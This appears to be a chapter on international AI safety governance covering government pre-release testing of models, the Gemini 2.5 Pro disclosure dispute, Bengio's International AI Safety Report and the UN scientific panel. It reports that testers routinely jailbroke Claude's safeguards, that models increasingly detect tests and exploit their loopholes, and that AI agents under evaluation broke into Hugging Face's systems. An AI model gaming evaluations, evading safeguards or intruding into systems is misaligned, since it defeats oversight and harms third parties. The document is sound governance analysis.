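| o1 | 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 46% | 46% |
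| o1 | Cybersecurity tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK | 79% | 90% |

Neither model was a large improvement on the older ones, and NIST warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most of the American institute's multiple-choice questions, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute withheld its biology results.

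The clearest finding was that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, could get past Claude's built-in safeguards. The US institute succeeded in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, and the UK institute found that it could do so "routinely". Other models had the same weakness. Anthropic released the model, as it was free to do, and NIST's summary mentions no change that the company made in response to the findings.

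In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had only brief access to the model, and expected users to find better ways of using it and of defeating its safeguards. The early version of o1 that they tested had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. The test scores may therefore have understated what o1 could do and given little information about how well its final protections worked.

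### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. It published a short model card 22 days later and a 17-page account of the safety tests on 28 April. In the longer document, Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said at the time that the company had also broken a promise made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models.

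On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis from 60 British parliamentarians, later 63. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quoted Google's reply that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested the model and that the company was keeping its commitments. But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the release in March.

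In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), parliamentarians relied on the commitments that Google had signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. (TIME and Nolan both misdate that summit to February.) The letter does not mention the Bletchley testing statement, which was less specific. In Seoul, Google had promised to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose how governments were involved. The parliamentarians asked Google to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name the testers of each model, with dates.

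The dispute was partly about when a model counts as released. Google called the March version "experimental" and said it had already run its own safety tests. The parliamentarians replied that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Their argument was stronger, because Google had offered the model to all its free users within days. By Google's own account, the British institute tested the model only after release, although participants at Bletchley had accepted testing both before and after. Google broke no law, and the words "as appropriate" in the Seoul text gave it some room to argue that it had broken no promise either.

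Google was not alone. When the letter appeared, xAI had still published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

### Testing in 2026

Google appears to have given the UK institute earlier access to its next major model. A parliamentary question in January 2026 assumed that the institute had received Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliament therefore cannot check which companies are cooperating unless they volunteer the information.

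Britain renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In October 2026 the institute reported on a July test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The test shows that the institute still had substantial access to at least one company's models, but not that it had this model before release.

Mistral, one of the ten companies at the Bletchley session, objected to having a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. It was responding to a critical survey of AI companies' safety practices, which Axios covered in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral publishes its models for others to download and adapt, and argued that customers can add the controls they need. Tests before release can establish less about such models, because customers may change them afterwards.

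The United States has moved furthest from the 2023 arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A Lawfare analysis in October described the result as a licensing system in practice. An American company that refuses a test may now have more to fear from its government than the Bletchley statement suggests, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was still declining to release information about the framework.

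Dario Amodei, who had welcomed the British institute in 2023, now wants legislation. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November 2026, he proposed requiring risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, placing evaluators inside the companies, and giving the government power to block risky training. The plan would supply the enforceable consequences that Kak had asked for. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself.

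## Yoshua Bengio's report on the state of the science

On 2 November 2023 the UK government announced an international report on frontier AI and named Yoshua Bengio as its chair. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He is one of the most prominent scientists to warn that AI could threaten humanity's existence. By December 2026 his teams had published an interim report, two full reports and two shorter updates. The United States supported the first full report but not the second.

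### What the governments agreed

The UK science department commissioned the report. Bengio would lead a writing group of academics, a panel of experts nominated by governments would advise him, and Britain would run the secretariat. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limits the task to summarising the best existing research and identifying priorities for more. The writers would produce no new material and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The UK wanted the report before the next summit.

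This agreement was separate from the testing deal, required nothing from the companies and had the support of far more governments. The UK listed 29 countries and the EU as supporters, one country more than had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration the day before. The testing statement lists only ten of those countries and the EU. China was among the other 19, so it backed this 2 November agreement even though Britain probably kept it out of Sunak's sessions.

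Sunak proposed the report at the Royal Society, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before he announced it after the leaders' talks. He originally wanted "a truly global expert panel", nominated by those attending the summit, to publish it. Ministers discussed the nominations in their parallel meeting. By 2 November, the plan was for the nominees to act as advisers while Bengio and writers he chose produced the text.

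### The comparison with the climate panel

Sunak said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had inspired the idea. Bengio made the same comparison in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The report and the IPCC both summarise existing research without telling governments what to do, but they work very differently.

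Bengio appoints his own writers and senior advisers, whereas governments nominate the IPCC's authors and elect the bureau of scientists that chooses among them. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio also had the final say over the scope and wording of the first report.

Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas Bengio's advisory panel only comments on drafts. When its members cannot agree, Bengio decides, and those who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. No government can therefore block a sentence it dislikes, which probably makes the report quicker to produce and blunter. But governments can also more easily disown findings they never approved.

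Bengio's report depends much more on one government than the IPCC does, which relies on voluntary contributions from many. Britain commissioned the report and owns the copyright, and nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The other five were at Mila, Bengio's institute.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the IPCC takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, which leaves time for extensive review. Bengio's team has published at least one report or update every year since 2024. To keep up with the field, the team's rules allow research that has not been peer-reviewed, if it is of high quality.

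### The editions so far

| Edition | Published | Experts | Who nominated the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| First key update, on capabilities and risks | 15 October 2025 | | |
| Second key update, on safeguards and risk management | 25 November 2025 | | |
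| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

Some accounts give higher numbers of countries. Greenberg wrote in *First International AI Safety Report Published Ahead of Summit* that more than 30 had mandated the first full report, but totals above 30 usually include international organisations such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

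The report's name also changed, from "State of the Science" to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and then, in January 2025, to the International AI Safety Report. The report replaced the term "frontier AI" with "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

The interim report came out days before the Seoul summit, meeting the UK's deadline. The UK had planned the full version for the last quarter of 2024, but it appeared in January 2025, shortly before the next summit, in Paris. The latest edition appears to be the February 2026 report, published before a summit in New Delhi.

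### The first full report

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) divided the risks of AI into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks from its spread through society. It found well-documented harm from scams, fake intimate images and biased systems, and growing evidence that AI could help with hacking and biological attacks. It also found that all existing techniques for reducing the risks had serious limitations.

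The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected.

Where experts disagreed, the report set out the range of opinion. It described broad agreement that AI at the time was not capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control, but wide disagreement about how likely that was in the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest possibility that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The report did not judge which view had the better case.

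The assessment of the risk from biological weapons has changed with each edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found no strong evidence that current systems made it easier to obtain dangerous pathogens than an internet search did. The edition published eight months later cited experiments in which a model's plans for producing biological weapons were sometimes better than those of human experts with internet access. One company had raised its rating of the danger from "low" to "medium".

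By February 2026, several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Being unable to rule this out is weaker than having evidence that a model has helped anyone do so. The writers still found it hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials holds attackers back.

### The second full report

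*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had continued to improve, but unevenly. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. The report found no effect on total employment, but there were signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

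They found that testing models before release, the subject of the other outcome of 2 November, had become less reliable. More models could tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release, even when a company gives outside testers full access.

The report covers disagreement about the future more systematically than the 2025 edition did. It presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. On jobs, it cites some economists who expect new work to replace what is lost and others who foresee much lower employment and wages. It describes substantial agreement on the main findings but does not settle the long-running dispute between Bengio and Yann LeCun, who has dismissed fears for humanity's existence as "complete B.S."

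### Too narrow, too slow, too little influence

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) credited the project with achieving a great deal in a short time, but criticised its narrow scope, limited set of participants and short initial mandate. It recommended a UN process on AI in general, involving all member states, and a separate, independent yearly report on the risks of advanced AI.

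Events have largely followed that plan. The report became a series, and the UN set up its own panel. Bengio's team also consulted a wider range of reviewers. For the 2026 edition, it sought comments from about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including five of the ten at Sunak's second session: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The senior advisers included Alondra Nelson, Stuart Russell, Marietje Schaake and Vidushi Marda.

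The 2026 edition, however, leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 report covered. Its writers defended the omissions, saying that analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and that the UN panel would look at the broader effects. This division of labour is sensible if the panel covers those subjects well. The new edition also has no chapter on market concentration, the danger that Kak had raised with the leaders at Bletchley Park.

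A yearly report also dates quickly. Work on the first full report ended in early December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced much better results from its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note. The team responded by publishing the two updates in autumn 2025.

Even so, parts of the 2026 edition soon looked out of date. It covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported that public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. METR only requires a model to succeed half the time, a lower standard than "reliably", but that can explain only part of the gap.

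The report's influence on policy is harder to judge. It makes no recommendations, so a government can accept every finding without changing any law. Bengio argues that the report has improved the debate. When the UK commissioned it in 2023, he said, people argued mostly from opinion and theory, whereas now "we're starting to have a much more mature discussion".

Researchers have used Bengio's report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by scientists, companies and officials on what safety research to do next, draws its proposals from the report and similar work. But Bengio was on the steering committee, so this is not independent evidence of the report's influence, and the statement concerns research more than law.

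### The American withdrawal

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* still listed a US member in July 2025, a lawyer from the Commerce Department. The panel list in the 2026 edition does not include the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

The other 28 countries that supported the project at Bletchley Park, including China, are still on the list, and New Zealand has joined them. The EU, the UN and the OECD also nominated members. Nominating an expert does not mean endorsing the text, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

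The Commerce Department did not explain the decision. On 20 February 2026, at the summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He objected to bureaucracy and central control, which a report without recommendations cannot impose. The administration may have disliked the content, or may have been avoiding international agreements in general. The report can continue, but it no longer has the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

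### The UN's own panel

When the UK announced Bengio's report, it said the analysis would inform the UN's advisory body on AI, which Guterres had described at the summit. That body finished its work in 2024 by proposing a permanent scientific panel. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. In March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

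The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI resembles the IPCC more closely than Bengio's report does, because it has a mandate from all the UN's member states. But its members serve as individuals, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, according to its *FAQ*. Their annual reports must cover the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, but exclude military uses. Like Bengio's report, they do not prescribe policy.

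The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it does not duplicate existing work and contrasts itself with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". Bengio's report fitted that description in 2023, when only one edition was planned, but it no longer does. Both efforts cover the risks of advanced AI, and the clearest difference is that the panel's subject is broader. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, also covers education, agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel's next report is due in May 2027.

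A panel with a wide membership can still fail to report its disagreements openly. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* complained that the panel presented a smooth consensus and acknowledged disagreement only by noting that "no member endorses every point". The critic also objected that the panel relied heavily on evidence from AI developers while warning that developers often test their own systems. The rules for Bengio's first report handled disagreement better because they let individual advisers put their objections on record.

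The UN panel can also publish short briefs between its yearly reports. It released the first in September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions for losing control had all been present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

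Seven months earlier, in February, Bengio's report had found that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. The incident is one reason for the change in tone, but the two groups also defined loss of control differently. Bengio's report used the term only for cases where nobody had a clear way to regain control. The UN panel's definition was broader and covered any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.
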